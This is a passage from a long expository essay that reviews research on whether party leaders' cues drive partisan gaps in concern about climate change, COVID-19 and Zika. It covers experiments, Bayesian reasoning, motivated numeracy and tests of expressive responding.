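The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula (2020) tried to separate those two influences in *Party Cues in the News*. They combined nearly 200 polls into two measures of climate scepticism, one quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and one yearly from 1986 to 2014. They then used automated text analysis to measure how often signals from each party's leaders appeared in the news over the same periods. This let them test whether Republican scepticism rose after Republican leaders spoke or after Democratic leaders did.

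*How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*, an essay by the same researchers for the Breakthrough Institute, describes the coverage in more detail. A message counted as pro-climate if it endorsed the scientific consensus or the need for policies to limit warming, and as anti-climate if it rejected either. Since the 1990s, between 90% and 100% of Democratic leaders' messages had been pro-climate. Republican leaders were much less consistent. Under 20% of their messages cast doubt on climate science while George W. Bush was president, and over 40% were anti-climate in Obama's second term. The two figures aren't quite comparable because the second also includes opposition to policy.

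Democrats were also far more visible. At various points they appeared in more than half of all news stories about climate change, while Republican cues had been declining since 2001 and eventually appeared in less than 10%. Put together, the figures imply that someone who read 100 climate stories in the Obama years might have found about 50 in which a Democrat called for action or endorsed the science, and about four in which a Republican rejected one or the other. (This assumes one message per politician per story, so it is only a rough guide.)

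Gore is the extreme case. In 2007, the year after his film, he featured in nearly a quarter of network broadcasts about climate change and more than half of Fox News Channel stories about it. Around the time of the film's release, 75% of Republicans viewed him unfavourably.

Republicans' scepticism about climate change rose and fell with the amount of Democratic messaging, and the messaging tended to change first. Merkley and Stecula interpret this as a backlash, in which Republicans heard Democrats take a position and moved away from it. They then ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Republicans who saw Democratic politicians endorse climate science gave more sceptical answers. The experiment avoids the problem of timing because the researchers decided who saw the endorsements, but it can't rule out expressive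 responding, where people answer to show party loyalty rather than to report what they believe.

A backlash is also a stronger reaction than the one Kahan describes, in which people give a rival's warning a likelihood ratio close to 1 and so barely change their beliefs. A warning lowers belief only if the ratio is below 1. Someone who thought warming was as likely as not, and who gave a Democrat's warning a ratio of 0.5, would end up thinking the odds were two to one against it. That would be sound reasoning only if Democrats were more likely to warn about warming when it was false than when it was true. Few people can literally believe that, which suggests that a backlash comes from loyalty or dislike rather than inference. Alternatively, people may have been reacting to something else that happened at the same time.

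The dates give some support to that alternative. If Republicans were reacting against Gore, their belief should have dropped when he was getting heavy news coverage. But in Gallup's polls, Republican belief was only slightly lower in 2007 than in 2001, and the steep fall came after 2008. Republicans may have reacted to Gore late, or they may have reacted to Obama, who was also a Democrat in the news and, unlike Gore in 2007, could sign a climate bill.

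Party cues in ordinary news articles may also have less effect on opinion than experiments suggest. In *The effect of real-news party cues*, Skytte (2025) argues that most experiments use artificially blunt cues, whereas real articles contain more information about policy and subtler signals about parties. Skytte tested a sample of 70 real articles instead. Most people barely changed their views on policy, according to PoliSciData's summary of the study, *Real News, Weak Party Cues*. Years of coverage could still have a larger effect than a single article, and belief in a danger may respond differently from opinions on policy.

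The econometrician Jan Magnus reaches a similar conclusion about the news with a different method, in a Tinbergen Institute working paper on American opinion about climate change. In his model, social pressure plays a much larger role than the media. When he simulates Republican control of every news outlet, which has never happened, concern in Democratic counties rises, though only marginally. That would be the backlash Merkley and Stecula describe, with the parties reversed.

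### Why coming first is not proof

Politicians who change position before the polls do may be anticipating a shift in opinion rather than causing it. For example, Republican activists might turn against a climate bill in January, and congressmen who fear a primary challenge might denounce it in February. Because polls include few activists, they might not register the change until June. A graph would then show the congressmen moving before the voters, even though the party's most active voters had moved first.

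A separate event can also move both series, one sooner than the other. When Congress takes up a bill to cap emissions, Democrats give speeches at once, and the news reports them that day. Republican voters may hear over the following months that the bill will raise their electricity prices, and become more doubtful about climate change. Democratic messages would then come before Republican doubt every time, even if no Republican had paid attention to them.

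Researchers try to deal with this by including other possible causes in the model, such as the economy. They can also check whether adding past messages improves a forecast of scepticism based on past scepticism. This test catches cases in which scepticism was rising anyway, but it doesn't catch a cause that nobody measured. A decade also contains only 40 quarters and a handful of big political events, so several causes will tend to rise together, and there is little data to separate them.

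### The account that blames organised denial

Many scholars instead attribute Republican doubt to industry and the conservative movement. The sociologists McCright and Dunlap say these groups defend industrial capitalism from criticism by denying that problems such as climate change matter. They had argued in 2003 that conservative think tanks helped keep the United States out of the Kyoto Protocol, and in 2014 Brulle traced the funding of the organisations involved. The best-known version of this explanation is in *Merchants of Doubt*, a 2010 book by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who add that journalists helped the campaign by giving contrarians equal space for the sake of balance.

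Merkley and Stecula reply in their Breakthrough Institute essay that the campaign didn't reach many people. Between 1984 and 2014, climate deniers appeared in no more than 25% of news articles on the subject. Industry groups appeared more often over time, but only 16% of their messages denied climate change, and most of those dated from around the time of Kyoto. Stories that stressed scientific uncertainty fell from nearly 45% of coverage in 1997 to around 10% in 2014. Of the articles the researchers read themselves, only 8% treated doubts about the science as equal to the consensus or rejected the consensus outright.

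The timing also supports their argument. They think the campaign's media presence peaked in the late 1990s. If the campaign had worked by persuading the public directly, belief should have fallen then, but Gallup found almost no change among Republicans between 1997 and 2001.

Their counts could still miss a good deal, because a presenter can dispute the consensus without quoting a sceptic. Merkley and Stecula acknowledge in the same essay that conservative outlets, and Fox News in particular, were far more likely than others to dispute the consensus, even though these outlets seldom quoted established sceptics. More importantly, they accept that the campaign may have influenced Republican politicians. If so, it could have caused much of the split through those politicians while hardly appearing in the news.

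There is also some evidence that denial persuades people who hear it. Common Dreams' *The Real Solution To Climate Polarization* (2016), an opinion article, criticises researchers for almost always testing messages in favour of climate action without an opposing message. It cites only one exception, in which a denial message lowered belief in climate change and favourable messages about jobs or national security had no effect. The article therefore argues for defeating Republican leaders in elections instead of looking for better slogans.

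An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the message and the messenger independently. If the denial campaign is responsible, its arguments should lower belief even when they come from an unknown scientist, and a warning about warming should affect Republicans about the same whether a Democrat or a scientist gives it. If rival cues are responsible, adding a Democrat's name to the warning should be enough to lower Republican belief, even without any denial. To test whether the campaign worked indirectly, through politicians, researchers would need to know which politicians it reached and when. Those politicians should have changed their position before their colleagues, and voters who trusted them should have followed.

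Both explanations could be partly right. Gore can give Republicans a motive to look for reasons to doubt climate change, and a think tank can supply those reasons.

### COVID-19 in early 2020

Party positions on COVID-19 were hard to predict at first. Republican senator Tom Cotton called for a ban on travel from China in January 2020, and President Trump restricted such travel at the end of the month. On February 24, Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker of the House, walked through San Francisco's Chinatown and encouraged people to visit. A week later, New York's Democratic mayor, Bill de Blasio, urged New Yorkers to go out on the town. But Trump also said that the virus was under control, and on February 28 he called the Democrats' criticism of his response their "new hoax".

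Accounts differ on how firmly the parties had taken sides on COVID-19 by early March 2020. Hegland and Zhang write in *A Partisan Pandemic* that the country "seemed poised to come together" after it reported its first known death on February 29. Faris, Clark and colleagues (2020) argue in *Polarization and the Pandemic* that the response was already "thoroughly politicized" several weeks before mid-March. Trump declared a national emergency on March 13. According to Merkley and Stecula's essay, many Republican leaders who had compared the virus to flu reversed course as it spread, and Republican opinion moved with them. The parties' messages then diverged again.

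Members of Congress left a better record because they tweeted constantly. *Elusive consensus* (Green, Edgerton and colleagues, 2020) covers every tweet they sent about COVID-19 from January 17, the date of the first, to March 31. There were 30,887, according to Ohio State University's *Twitter posts reveal polarization in Congress on COVID-19* (2020). To measure how far apart the parties were, the researchers tested how well a computer program could identify the sender's party. Given only a tweet's text and date, it was right 76% of the time. Jon Green, one of the researchers, said the split appeared quickly once the parties began to work out what the issue meant for them politically.

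The baseline for the 76% accuracy may be higher than 50%. If one party had sent 60% of the tweets, a program that always guessed that party would be right 60% of the time. Also, the actual program detects any difference in wording, including differences unrelated to how dangerous the virus is. If one party wrote more about hospitals and the other more about small businesses, the program could sort their tweets quite well even if both parties were equally alarmed. Box-Steffensmeier and Moses (2021), in *Meaningful messaging*, looked at tone instead and also found clear differences between the parties. A message's tone affected how much the public engaged with it and how far it spread, so politicians could see which tone was getting them attention.

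*Examining the Left‐Right Divide Through the Lens of a Global Crisis* cites tweets analyzed by Green and colleagues as evidence that leaders split well before most Americans felt threatened. This fits Relihan and colleagues' finding that party was only weakly related to fear among the public in spring, but more strongly by autumn. The evidence that leaders moved first is stronger for COVID-19 than for climate change, because the whole sequence took months and NORC had recorded people's parties before it began. But Relihan and colleagues' surveys started two months after the first tweet, so they can't show whether voters had already begun to disagree in February.

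News coverage carried the disagreement to a larger audience, though the extent is disputed. *Politicization and Polarization in COVID-19 News Coverage* (Hart, Chinn and Soroka, 2020) studied newspapers and network television from March to May 2020. Newspapers mentioned politicians more often than scientists, while network news featured the two about equally. Both used very different language around Democrats and Republicans. In the University of Michigan's *Early COVID-19 news coverage amplified political divide*, Soroka said that such coverage was likely to amplify partisan differences.

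Myers (2025), in *Politicizing the Pandemic?*, found nearly the opposite in front-page articles published between February 21 and May 15 of the same year. Few articles in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and a random sample of local newspapers presented the pandemic as a contest between the parties, and such articles were especially rare in the local papers. Both findings can be true. A story about a governor closing the schools counts towards politicization in the first study because it mentions a politician, even if it mentions no conflict. Many Americans may have learned what their leaders thought of the virus from stories that simply reported what the government had done.

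Partisan media doesn't easily explain the early split either. Hegland and Zhang tested whether using conservative media explained polarisation over the virus, and their data didn't support the idea.

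## Experiments: what a party's endorsement does to concern

The dates of speeches and polls can't establish whether leaders change voters' minds, so researchers also run experiments. They randomly assign people to read versions of a description of a policy or danger that differ only in who endorses it. With enough participants, the groups will be roughly alike in age, news habits and earlier opinions, so any difference in their answers most likely comes from the endorsement. Merkley and Stecula used this design when they told some Republicans that Democratic politicians endorsed climate science.

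Most of these experiments measure support for a policy rather than worry about a danger, and people learn more from a party's endorsement of a policy than from its concern about a danger. A Republican who hears that Democrats like a welfare bill learns something about the bill, because the two parties want different things from welfare. He learns much less about a virus from hearing that Democrats are afraid of it.

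### Party endorsements of a welfare policy

In *Party Over Policy*, Cohen (2003) recruited 79 students with strong party loyalties, 48 of them liberal and 31 conservative. Each read what looked like a newspaper report on either a generous or a stringent state welfare proposal. Under the generous proposal, a family with one child would receive almost $800 a month for up to eight years, plus full medical insurance, food stamps and college tuition. Under the stringent one, it would receive $250 a month for at most a year and a half and few other benefits. The report also said either that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the proposal, or the reverse. Students rated the proposal from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour).

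| Students and policy | Rating when Democrats support it | Rating when Republicans support it |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals, generous policy | 5.22 | 3.75 |
| Liberals, stringent policy | 5.70 | 2.55 |
| Conservatives, generous policy | 2.38 | 6.13 |
| Conservatives, stringent policy | 3.00 | 4.86 |

Liberals and conservatives each supported whatever policy their own party supported. Conservatives gave the highest rating in the table to a policy more generous than any real American welfare programme at the time.

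The students did have views about welfare. Cohen gave 54 other liberals the same policies, and those who read nothing about the parties preferred the generous one, by 4.75 to 3.31. Those who read that Democrats backed the stringent policy, or that Republicans backed the generous one, preferred the stringent policy, by 5.00 to 3.20. Students who said they knew a lot about welfare followed their party as closely as the others did.

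In a further study with conservative students, those who knew the parties' positions remembered about as many details of the policies (9.8 on average) as those who didn't (10.1), so inattention doesn't seem to explain the effect of an endorsement. Cohen thinks an endorsement changes what people take a policy to be. A Republican who hears that his party supports a job training scheme may think of it as teaching people to help themselves, when he would otherwise have thought of it as giving money away. The students said that the details of the proposal had influenced them far more than their party had.

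In a small follow-up, Cohen had 29 liberal students put their unsigned questionnaires in sealed envelopes and drop them in a box. Those who had read that Democrats opposed the generous policy rated it 4.07, compared with 5.20 among those who had read nothing about the parties. If the students had only wanted to look loyal in front of the researcher, privacy should have removed most of that difference. Even in private, though, they may have answered to express support for their party rather than to report what they thought of the policy.

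### Own party or rival party

In the first of these studies, each student learned both parties' positions at once, so a liberal's lower rating could have come from Democratic opposition or Republican support. The political scientist Stephen Nicholson separated the two in an experiment during the 2008 presidential campaign. He describes it in *Polarizing Cues* (American Journal of Political Science, 2014), a summary of his 2012 article in the same journal.

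John McCain and Barack Obama took the same position on certain immigration and housing policies, so Nicholson could truthfully attribute each policy to either candidate. Some participants read the policy alone, some read that McCain supported it, and some read that Obama did. A candidate's support didn't make members of his own party more likely to support a policy, but it made members of the other party more likely to oppose it. President Bush's endorsement likewise made Democrats more likely to oppose a policy without persuading Republicans. Naming a politician had more effect than naming a party.

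Supporters responded to the rival's cue but not to their own candidate's. This fits Merkley and Stecula's claim that Republicans reacted against Democratic warnings about the climate more than they followed Republican doubts. But supporters may already have known their own candidate's position, in which case naming him would have told them nothing new.

### Climate and COVID-19 policies

*Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy* (Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman, 2018) reports a similar experiment, run in 2014 with a national panel of 1,056 people. Participants first said whether they agreed that climate change was happening, that humans were largely responsible, that it was dangerous and that cutting emissions would reduce it. On average, 93% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans agreed more than they disagreed. They then read about a plan, supposedly proposed by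 members of Congress, to put a price on carbon emissions.

The researchers varied both the plan and the party behind it. Half the participants read about cap-and-trade, which limits total emissions and lets companies trade permits. Democratic politicians had long championed it. The others read about a carbon tax whose revenue the government would return to taxpayers, an idea some prominent conservatives supported. Members of both parties rated either plan higher when their own party backed it and lower when the other party did. They also overestimated how much party swayed other people, and these mistaken beliefs influenced their own support.

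In a follow-up article, Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) argue that this preference for one's own party largely explains the opposition to climate policy that differences in belief about climate change cannot. A Republican can accept that the planet is warming and still reject a Democratic bill about it. Party loyalty may sometimes shape belief in climate change too. Inglis, the Republican congressman who lost his seat in 2010, said that in the 1990s he had dismissed climate change without looking into the science because Al Gore championed the issue.

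In *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies*, Flores, Cole and colleagues (2022) used the design with almost 13,000 participants in Brazil, Israel, Italy, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each participant read about a pandemic management plan from liberal politicians, conservative politicians, a coalition of both, or nonpartisan experts. People generally preferred plans from politicians on their own side, but plans from experts and coalitions had wider support.

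A follow-up experiment with American participants, on international vaccine distribution, gave the same result. Flores and colleagues conclude that Americans were not unusually divided, and that sorting politicians into "us" and "them" was enough to divide people. The experiment shows that people in all these countries would respond to opposing cues, but not that their leaders were sending such cues.

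### Republican endorsements of the vaccine

Two experiments tested whether Republican leaders could make their supporters more willing to take the COVID-19 vaccine. In one, Sophia Pink and colleagues recruited 1,480 unvaccinated Republicans in spring 2021. Some saw Donald Trump and other Republicans endorse the vaccine, some saw Joe Biden and other Democrats endorse it, and a control group saw neither. Intentions to get vaccinated were 5.7% higher after the Republican endorsement than in the control group, and 7.0% higher than after the Democratic one.

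The difference between the two figures suggests that the Democratic endorsement lowered vaccination intentions by only about 1%. Republicans here mostly followed their own leaders, whereas people in Nicholson's experiment reacted only to the other side's leaders. Trump had more room to change minds than McCain did, because many of his supporters had not expected him to promote vaccination.

People can say they intend to get vaccinated without doing it, so Bradley Larsen and colleagues counted doses. In October 2021 they spent about $100,000 on YouTube advertisements that showed 27 seconds of Trump recommending the vaccine on Fox News, and they randomly chose which counties would see them. In a 2023 article, they estimated that the campaign added an average of 103 vaccinations in each of the 1,014 counties that were shown the advertisements, or about 104,000 in total.

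That would be less than a dollar of advertising per dose, but the estimate is imprecise. If the advertisements had done nothing, a result at least this favourable would still have occurred by chance about one time in ten. The experiment's main strength is that people came across the endorsement while watching videos at home, and the result measured whether they went out and got an injection.

### A new danger: the Zika experiment

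Unlike the experiments above, *Culturally Antagonistic Memes and the Zika Virus* (Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues, 2017) started with a danger that had not yet become political. Zika is a mosquito-borne virus that can cause babies to be born with abnormally small heads. When it was spreading through Latin America in early 2016, surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found no meaningful differences by ideology or religion in how Americans responded to it. But campaigners had begun to link Zika to their own causes, some blaming climate change and others immigration.

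The researchers wanted to know why people fight over so few dangers. Americans don't divide by cultural group over medical X-rays or power lines, for instance. The researchers suggest that a danger becomes divisive when people argue about it in terms that insult another group's way of life. They think this happened with the vaccine against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. The vaccine's manufacturer lobbied state legislatures to make it compulsory for schoolgirls, and many parents first heard of it through political news. States had earlier required a vaccine against hepatitis B, another sexually transmitted virus that causes cancer, with little dispute. Most parents had learned about that vaccine from their children's doctors.

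To test this idea, they showed each of 2,400 American adults one of three news stories between April 22 and May 11, 2016. All three stories gave the same accurate account of Zika's effects and the same official advice about sex and pregnancy. The first had a plain public health headline. The second reported a warning from an invented environmental group, Save our Planet, that global warming could spread the virus. The third reported a warning from an invented campaign group, Protect America's Borders, that immigrants could spread it.

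Participants rated the risk that Zika posed to health in the United States and how concerned they were that it would reach their area. Kahan and colleagues combined the two answers into one score, where 0 is about average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. They compared people by cultural outlook, not party, using two scales. One ran from hierarchical (comfortable with differences in status) to egalitarian, and the other from individualist (opposed to government interference) to communitarian.

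| Cultural outlook | Public health story | Global warming story | Immigration story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | −0.20 | −0.49 | 0.16 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 0.13 | −0.08 | 0.27 |
| Egalitarian individualists | −0.07 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.05 |

Hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians are the two groups that disagree most about climate change. After the public health story, egalitarian communitarians were already more worried about Zika, by 0.45 standard deviations. The difference grew to 0.75 after the global warming story, but it reversed after the immigration story, which left hierarchical individualists 0.21 more worried. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summary of the results, *Framing by political advocacy groups may jeopardize public understanding of Zika*, the immigration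 story made one group less worried about Zika than the public health story had.

The global warming story widened the gap only by making hierarchical individualists less worried. Egalitarian communitarians presumably sympathised with the environmental group, but they were exactly as worried as after the plain story. The story therefore produced the dismissal expected from the social mechanism, but not the rise in concern expected from social reward. The immigration story produced both effects, raising concern among hierarchical individualists by 0.36 and lowering it among egalitarian communitarians by 0.30.

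Each measure of the gap has a margin of error of about 0.2, so the widening from 0.45 to 0.75 is barely large enough to rule out chance. The reversal between the global warming and immigration stories is more certain because the change, nearly a full standard deviation, is far too large to come from chance differences in who read which story.

Both political stories also lowered average scores on a 16-question test of knowledge about Zika, by 0.12 standard deviations. The two opposed groups were more likely to believe some false statements after reading the story in which fear of Zika suited their outlook. This effect was strongest among people who did well on a separate test of science comprehension. Among those who scored one standard deviation above average, the chance of wrongly saying that Europe had an outbreak was 27 percentage points higher when fear suited their outlook than when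 it didn't. Among people with average scores, it was 4 points higher.

Participants made the same kind of mistake about the statement that infected people always develop noticeable symptoms soon afterwards. The statement sounds frightening but is reassuring, because someone who believes it may think that a partner without symptoms can't pass on the virus. This suggests that people judged the statement by how alarming it felt, not by what it implied.

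None of the stories changed support for measures against Zika, such as more money for public health or work on a vaccine. Most participants already supported these measures, so support had little room to rise. Kahan and colleagues argue that repeated exposure might eventually divide people over policy too, but one story gives no evidence of that.

The experiment didn't produce a party gap, which is its biggest limitation as an explanation of such gaps. When Kahan and colleagues replaced cultural outlook with left–right politics, they couldn't reproduce their results. They think cultural outlook is a better measure of the relevant group loyalties. That may be true, but the party gaps on climate change and COVID-19 appear when pollsters ask people only which party they support. The stories in the experiment also named no party or politician. The experiment does show that concern about a new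 danger can take on the divisions of an older dispute, which could be an early step towards a party gap.

### Dislike of the remedy

Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay tested one of the rival explanations, dislike of the proposed solution, in a 2014 article, *Solution Aversion*. They asked people whether they agreed with a scientific estimate of future warming after reading about a possible solution. Among Republicans, 22% agreed when the solution was government regulation, compared with 55% when it was the free market, including profitable green technology. Democrats' answers did not depend on the solution.

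Democrats are probably not immune to this, though many of them have no strong objection to either solution. In another of Campbell and Kay's experiments, people who favoured gun control played down the danger of violent burglary when the proposed solution was looser gun laws. Kahan and other colleagues found a similar effect in an experiment on geoengineering (cooling the planet by technical means). People who had first read about geoengineering disagreed less with one another about whether a climate study was sound than people who had read about stricter limits on emissions.

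This could also explain the Zika results, since each group dismissed Zika when taking it seriously would have strengthened the case for a policy it disliked. If global warming spreads the virus, that is another reason to limit emissions, which hierarchical individualists tend to oppose. If immigrants spread it, that is another reason to tighten the border, which egalitarian communitarians tend to oppose. An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by having the environmental group warn about Zika but recommend something nobody minds, such as mosquito nets.

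Van Boven and colleagues' results suggest that dislike of the remedy is not a complete explanation, because support for the same plan depended on which party had proposed it. But their participants judged a remedy, whereas Campbell and Kay's judged a danger. Both effects may operate at once, since a rival party's warning often comes with that party's solution.

### Arguments still persuade

An endorsement may matter less when people have more information about what it endorses. The political scientist John Bullock tested this with realistic news articles about changes to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes (*Online Appendix to "Party Cues and Policy in an Informed Electorate"*, 2011). Ten of each article's sixteen paragraphs described the policy, compared with one or two paragraphs in Cohen's reports. Some articles said the state would expand Medicaid,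 and others said it would cut it. The articles either gave no information about the parties or reported that about 90% of one party voted for the bill and about 90% of the other voted against it.

In Bullock's two experiments, with 6,186 adults in total, changing the policy from an expansion to a cut moved people's attitudes by 21% to 28% of the scale. Swapping the parties' positions moved them by 9% to 11%. By Bullock's calculation, the figures in Cohen's experiments were 15% to 21% for the policy and 25% to 43% for the parties. Cohen had chosen students with extreme views, so they were more likely to care about party than Bullock's ordinary adults. Bullock's longer articles probably also weakened the effect of party, since they gave people enough information to judge the bill for themselves.

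Recent work supports that second explanation. The psychologist Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London, found that people relied less on party cues when they had clear information about a policy (NOMIS Foundation, *Policy over party*, 2026). Encouraging people to think harder about politics made no measurable difference, which suggests that telling people to reflect may not reduce partisanship.

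In 2023, Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested whether an argument still persuades people when they know their own party's leader rejects its conclusion. They showed 4,531 American partisans arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues, sometimes telling them that their leader, Trump or Biden, took the opposite view. The leaders' positions influenced people, often more than the arguments did. But the arguments persuaded people by about the same amount whether or not they were told that their leader disagreed.

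Suppose an argument raises a Republican's support for a policy by 4 points on a 100-point scale, and Trump's opposition lowers it by 6. If the two effects simply add, his support falls by 2 points when he hears both. If Trump's opposition made him ignore the argument, his support would fall by the full 6. Tappin and colleagues' results looked like simple addition. This is some evidence against the theory of identity-protective cognition, but people whose leaders take opposite positions will still end up further apart, so the party gap remains.

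### When following a cue is sound reasoning

People can respond strongly to a party cue without being biased. Suppose Anna and Ben each think there is a 50% chance that a new chemical is dangerous, and then a party warns about it. Anna trusts the party and thinks it is three times as likely to warn when a danger is real as when it isn't. Bayes' rule multiplies her odds of 1:1 by 3, giving 3:1, or a 75% chance of danger. Ben distrusts the party and thinks it is only half as likely to warn when a danger is real as when it isn't, so his odds fall to 1:2, or 33%. Their estimates now differ by 42 percentage points, though both applied the rule correctly.

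Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and Rand raised this kind of objection in 2020. Like Daphne and Rita, people in different parties may start with different beliefs, and they may also trust different sources. So if they react differently to the same message in an experiment, that alone doesn't show that they are protecting an identity.

This is more convincing when the party has endorsed a policy than when it has warned of a physical danger. If Democrats usually support bills that a Republican dislikes, their support for a bill he knows nothing about is a good reason to expect to dislike it, so Ben's ratio of 0.5 is easy to defend. Most of the results from Cohen, Nicholson, Van Boven and Flores could arise in this way. The same ratio is much harder to defend for a physical danger, as it was for Republicans who reacted against Democrats' climate warnings. If Ben thinks the party raises alarms without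 regard to the facts, he should use a ratio of 1 and stay at 50%. He and Anna would still end up 25 points apart.

An unexpected result from Cohen suggests that some people weigh a source sensibly. Students rated a policy higher when they wouldn't have expected the party backing it to do so. When Republicans backed the policy, students gave the generous version an average rating of 4.94 and the stringent version 3.70. A politician who argues against his party's usual position is more likely to have a good reason, which could also explain why Trump was a useful spokesman for vaccines.

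The disagreement is over how people arrive at their ratios, and whether group loyalty distorts them, as Kahan thinks. Ben is reasoning well if he distrusts the party because its past warnings were false. If he distrusts it because his friends despise it, he is applying the rule correctly to a biased number. He reaches 33% in both cases, so most experiments can't distinguish them, because they record only the final answer.

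Kahan's best-known attempt to tell the difference is an experiment, published in 2017, on what he and his colleagues call motivated numeracy. They gave 1,111 Americans a table of results from an invented trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 improved and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 improved and 21 got worse. Patients did better without the cream, since 84% of them improved, compared with 75% of those who used it. At a glance, though, the cream seems to work, because 223 is the biggest number in the table.

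Other participants saw the same figures presented as changes in crime in cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers were more likely to get the skin cream question right, but on the gun ban question they had this advantage mainly when the right answer suited their politics. As a result, the answers of the most numerate liberals and conservatives were further apart than those of the least numerate. Kahan and his colleagues concluded that people use their skill to defend what their group believes.

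Careful people might behave the same way without caring what their group thinks. Someone who is already confident that gun bans reduce crime will be surprised by the opposite answer, check the sum again and spot the mistake, but will have no reason to recheck an answer they expected. Emil Persson and colleagues did not clearly reproduce the result in a preregistered replication published in 2021. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans.

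These replications make the Zika results a little less persuasive too, because Kahan and colleagues relied on a similar pattern there. They thought it unlikely that people were just using the campaign groups as a shortcut, because the people best at science, who should need shortcuts least, showed the strongest effect on false beliefs. But they also said the experiment couldn't settle the matter.

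*The political polarization of COVID-19 treatments among physicians and laypeople* (Levin, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) found evidence on both sides of the dispute. Political ideology predicted critical care doctors' beliefs about COVID-19 treatments, as it did the general public's. This was partly because partisans had seen different information, especially on cable news, which could divide even people who reason well. But partisans also interpreted the same information differently. Medical training doesn't seem to have prevented this, even though the doctors' patients depended on them to get the answer right.

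### How long the effects last

Most experiments measure the effect of an endorsement a few minutes after people read it. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) measured effects again after at least four weeks. In September 2025, they had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discuss a political issue of their choice with an AI chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to present itself as a Democrat or a Republican, and to agree or disagree with the participant.

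People who talked to a member of the other party who agreed with them felt warmer towards that party afterwards. People who talked to a member of their own party who disagreed with them felt a little cooler towards their own side. Neither kind of conversation changed people's own opinions on the issue. In a follow-up survey answered by 1,627 of them, the only remaining effect was that people who had met disagreement from their own side thought their party was further from their own view.

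The unchanged opinions are not strong evidence against the influence of party cues. Participants had chosen an issue they cared about and written down their position just before the conversation, so they were unlikely to give it up after a few messages. A chatbot that claims to be a Republican also has far less authority than a president. Cohen argued that group influence works best when people have no settled idea of what they are judging, and Americans were closer to that position with COVID-19 in early 2020.

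The effects of an endorsement do not always fade. Bullock's appendix lists a 2010 experiment in which a bipartisan endorsement of a candidate had no immediate effect but influenced people's intended vote by 12% to 16% two weeks later. This single result could be a fluke, and the experiment measured support for a candidate rather than concern about a danger.

Experimental settings probably exaggerate some effects and hide others. Participants have to read material they could skip at home. The cues are also unusually blunt, as Skytte pointed out. But a real voter may hear the same cue hundreds of times and exchange it with friends, which a twenty-minute experiment can't reproduce.

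An experiment can also miss the effect of party cues if participants have already heard them for years. Kahan and colleagues point out that if their participants had already seen many stories linking Zika to global warming or immigration, one more would probably have made little difference. Almost every American has now heard which party worries about climate change. If a Democrat's warning had no effect on Republicans in an experiment today, such warnings might never have affected them, or might have had their full effect years ago.

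## Behaviour, money and deaths: whether people meant what they told pollsters

Polls and most experiments record only what people say. A Republican who tells a pollster that he isn't worried about the coronavirus may still wash his hands, avoid restaurants and get vaccinated. If stated worry were only a show of loyalty, Democrats and Republicans who faced the same risk would behave alike, and the gap between their answers would shrink if wrong answers cost them money. Researchers have tested this by paying people for correct answers, tracking phones, counting deaths and comparing house prices.

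### Paying for correct answers

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, tested for expressive responding by rewarding some participants for correct answers. They asked factual questions that Democrats and Republicans tend to answer differently, such as whether inflation fell under a particular president. The rewarded participants entered a raffle for an Amazon gift card, and their chance of winning depended on how many questions they got right, according to Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay* (2013). The rest got no reward. Rewarding correct answers cut the gaps between the parties' answers by about 55%, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Political Ignorance and Partisan Bias Go Down When Survey Respondents Are Rewarded*.

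In a second experiment, the researchers also paid some people for admitting that they didn't know, and the gaps shrank even more (Nieman Lab, 2013). Part of the original gap was therefore guesswork. Someone who doesn't know whether unemployment rose under a president will often pick the answer that suits their party, without quite lying or being convinced it's true.

The 55% is only a rough measure of display. Money may make people think harder, or give the official figure even if they distrust it, and either would make display look more common than it is. But some people may value criticizing the other party more than a slightly better chance of a gift card, which would make display look less common than it is.

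Schaffner and Luks (2018), in *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?*, avoided these problems by asking a question that nobody could honestly get wrong. Two or three days after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017, they showed 1,388 Americans two photographs of inauguration crowds, labelled only A and B (IFLScience's *Trump supporters and the emperor's new crowd size*). Barack Obama's 2009 crowd nearly filled the National Mall, while Trump's left large empty spaces. One in seven Trump supporters said the emptier photo showed more people, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters and 3% of non-voters, according to Good Authority's *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration*. Ross and Levy (2023) repeated the experiment and found the same effect, though smaller.

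The comparison with nonvoters suggests that about 11% of Trump supporters knowingly gave a false answer. More might do so on a vaguer question, because they would feel less foolish. But six in seven answered correctly, even during a heated argument about the size of that crowd.

Researchers have found strong evidence of expressive responding on some questions and none on others, as Graham and Yair (2023) point out, so questions about a danger need their own tests. Their study of the false claim that Trump won the 2020 election found that people who believed it confidently tended to keep believing it.

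### Paid predictions about COVID-19

Allcott, Boxell and colleagues (2020), in *Polarization and public health*, used money to test whether people meant their answers. Between April 4 and 7, 2020, they asked 2,000 American adults to predict how many new COVID-19 cases the country would confirm that month. They told 1,013 of the respondents that ten people, picked at random, would each receive $100, minus $1 for every percentage point by which their prediction was wrong.

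Strong Democrats predicted about 231,000 cases on average, and strong Republicans about 174,000. The actual number was about 902,000, so both groups were far too optimistic. The gap between them was slightly wider when people were paid for accuracy, but that difference could easily be chance.

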